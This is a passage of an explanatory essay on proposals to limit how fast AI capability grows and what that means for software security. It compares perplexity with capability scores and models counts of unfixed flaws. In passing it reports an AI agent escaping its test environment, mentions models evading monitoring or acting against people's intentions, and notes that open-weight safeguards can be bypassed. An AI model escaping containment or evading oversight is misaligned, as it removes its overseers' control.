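Labs could also reduce the number of new flaws by limiting how quickly capability grows. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Brockman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, propose that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

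Altman and Brockman did not propose a plateau. They count defense against cyberattacks among AI's benefits and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, Stephen Downes (2026) thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh if labs would stop at a threshold they couldn't safely cross. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

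Whether such thresholds would help software defenders depends on what labs must show before crossing them. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab could meet that condition while Linux still had hundreds of unfixed flaws that the new model could find. If labs also had to wait until the makers of critical software had used the model to find and fix flaws in their programs, each threshold would guarantee defenders a head start.

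#### Which number should labs limit?

OpenAI suggests limiting *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, the *pretraining loss*, which ranks models in the same order.

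Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a few days earlier and published the company's own figures, even though the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considers the measure a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models supports that point.

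Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Labs measure loss after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and before *reinforcement learning*, in which it practices tasks such as writing code. A limit on loss therefore misses improvements from reinforcement learning.

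Faisal reports figures from Kaplan's article that show how large those improvements can be. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. This matters for security because finding flaws and building exploits are long tasks that a model can practice, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically to do both.

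Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would respond to the limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that a lab could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. He also argues that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

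In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under a limit on perplexity. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity, and found that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. He concludes that the limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also holds for the leading labs' closed models, which he calls far from certain.

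If jumps exposed new flaws in proportion to that progress, the 289 open flaws in the illustration would fall to about 150, or to between 101 and 217 given Ivanov's range. Cutting repair time from 90 days to 30 would help defenders more, leaving 92 open.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the labs to check the figures. According to Faisal, Kaplan's proposal could work alongside one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The delay is meant to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight, but defenders could also use those days to search their code with the new model.

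None of these measures tracks hacking ability directly. A limit meant to slow the discovery of new flaws would have to be based on which flaws a model can find and exploit in software that earlier models have already searched. Labs could test this before release, but any model that exceeded the limit would already exist, and the lab would have to keep it from being stolen.

### What a plateau would leave in place

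If AI progress leveled off, attackers would keep every model they already had. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, and that users can get around its safeguards by retraining it or finding the right prompts. Slower developers would also catch up with the best labs, which would end defenders' head start. That would do little harm to Firefox, whose developers could finish their repairs before then, but it would hurt owners of machines that never get updates.

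Attackers could also keep getting more out of the same models. If computing became ten times cheaper, they could afford ten times as many attempts, including searches for flaws that a model finds only once in thousands of runs. Defenders could do the same, and their searches should shrink the stock of old flaws. But the timing of the plateau would matter. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, attackers have the most usable flaws when each side finds about half of them, so if AI stalled at that point, defenders would still have a lot of searching to do.

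A pause in releases could make the next jump worse. Suppose labs release nothing for two years but keep improving their methods, and their next model exposes as many flaws as eight ordinary jumps. Programmers would have 2,400 flaws to repair at once, instead of 300 every three months. The pause would still help if programmers used it to clear their backlogs and speed up their repairs.

#### A plateau that binds only some labs

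If only cautious labs stopped improving their models, defenders who rely on those labs could be worse off. Suppose an attacker's models keep improving and defenders learn of each new set of flaws 180 days after the attacker does, a head start of −180 days. With four jumps a year and 90-day repair, about 881 flaws would be open on average, three times as many as under equal access.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly for this reason. They report that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that stopping came "at a real competitive cost". Competitors were free to continue. The National Academies doubt that even controls on access will last, and a worldwide halt would be much harder to maintain than a delay of a few months.

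At a minimum, the United States and China would have to agree to limit AI progress and be able to detect secret training. Limits on computing power are the easiest to check because the largest data centers are hard to hide. But if labs can train frontier models with less computing power than outsiders believed, inspectors would have to watch many more places.

#### The tools defenders would lose

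If AI stopped improving, so would the tools that speed up repairs. Programmers would keep introducing flaws in new code, and defenders would have to find and fix them with the models they already had. If AI had stopped improving in August, when 1Password published its test of AI-written patches, people would still have to review nearly every complicated fix.

Labs might try to improve models' defensive skills while holding back their attack skills. This is difficult for finding flaws and checking patches, because a model that can tell whether a patch leaves another way in can also find that way in. It may be more feasible for mathematical proof and for translating old C code into memory-safe languages, since a model can get better at both without practicing attacks. However, better reasoning about code would probably also make the model better at attacks.

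These tools could also make a plateau unnecessary for some software. If AI stopped improving before it could produce proofs for something the size of the Linux kernel, the kernel would still depend on searching for bugs and patching them.
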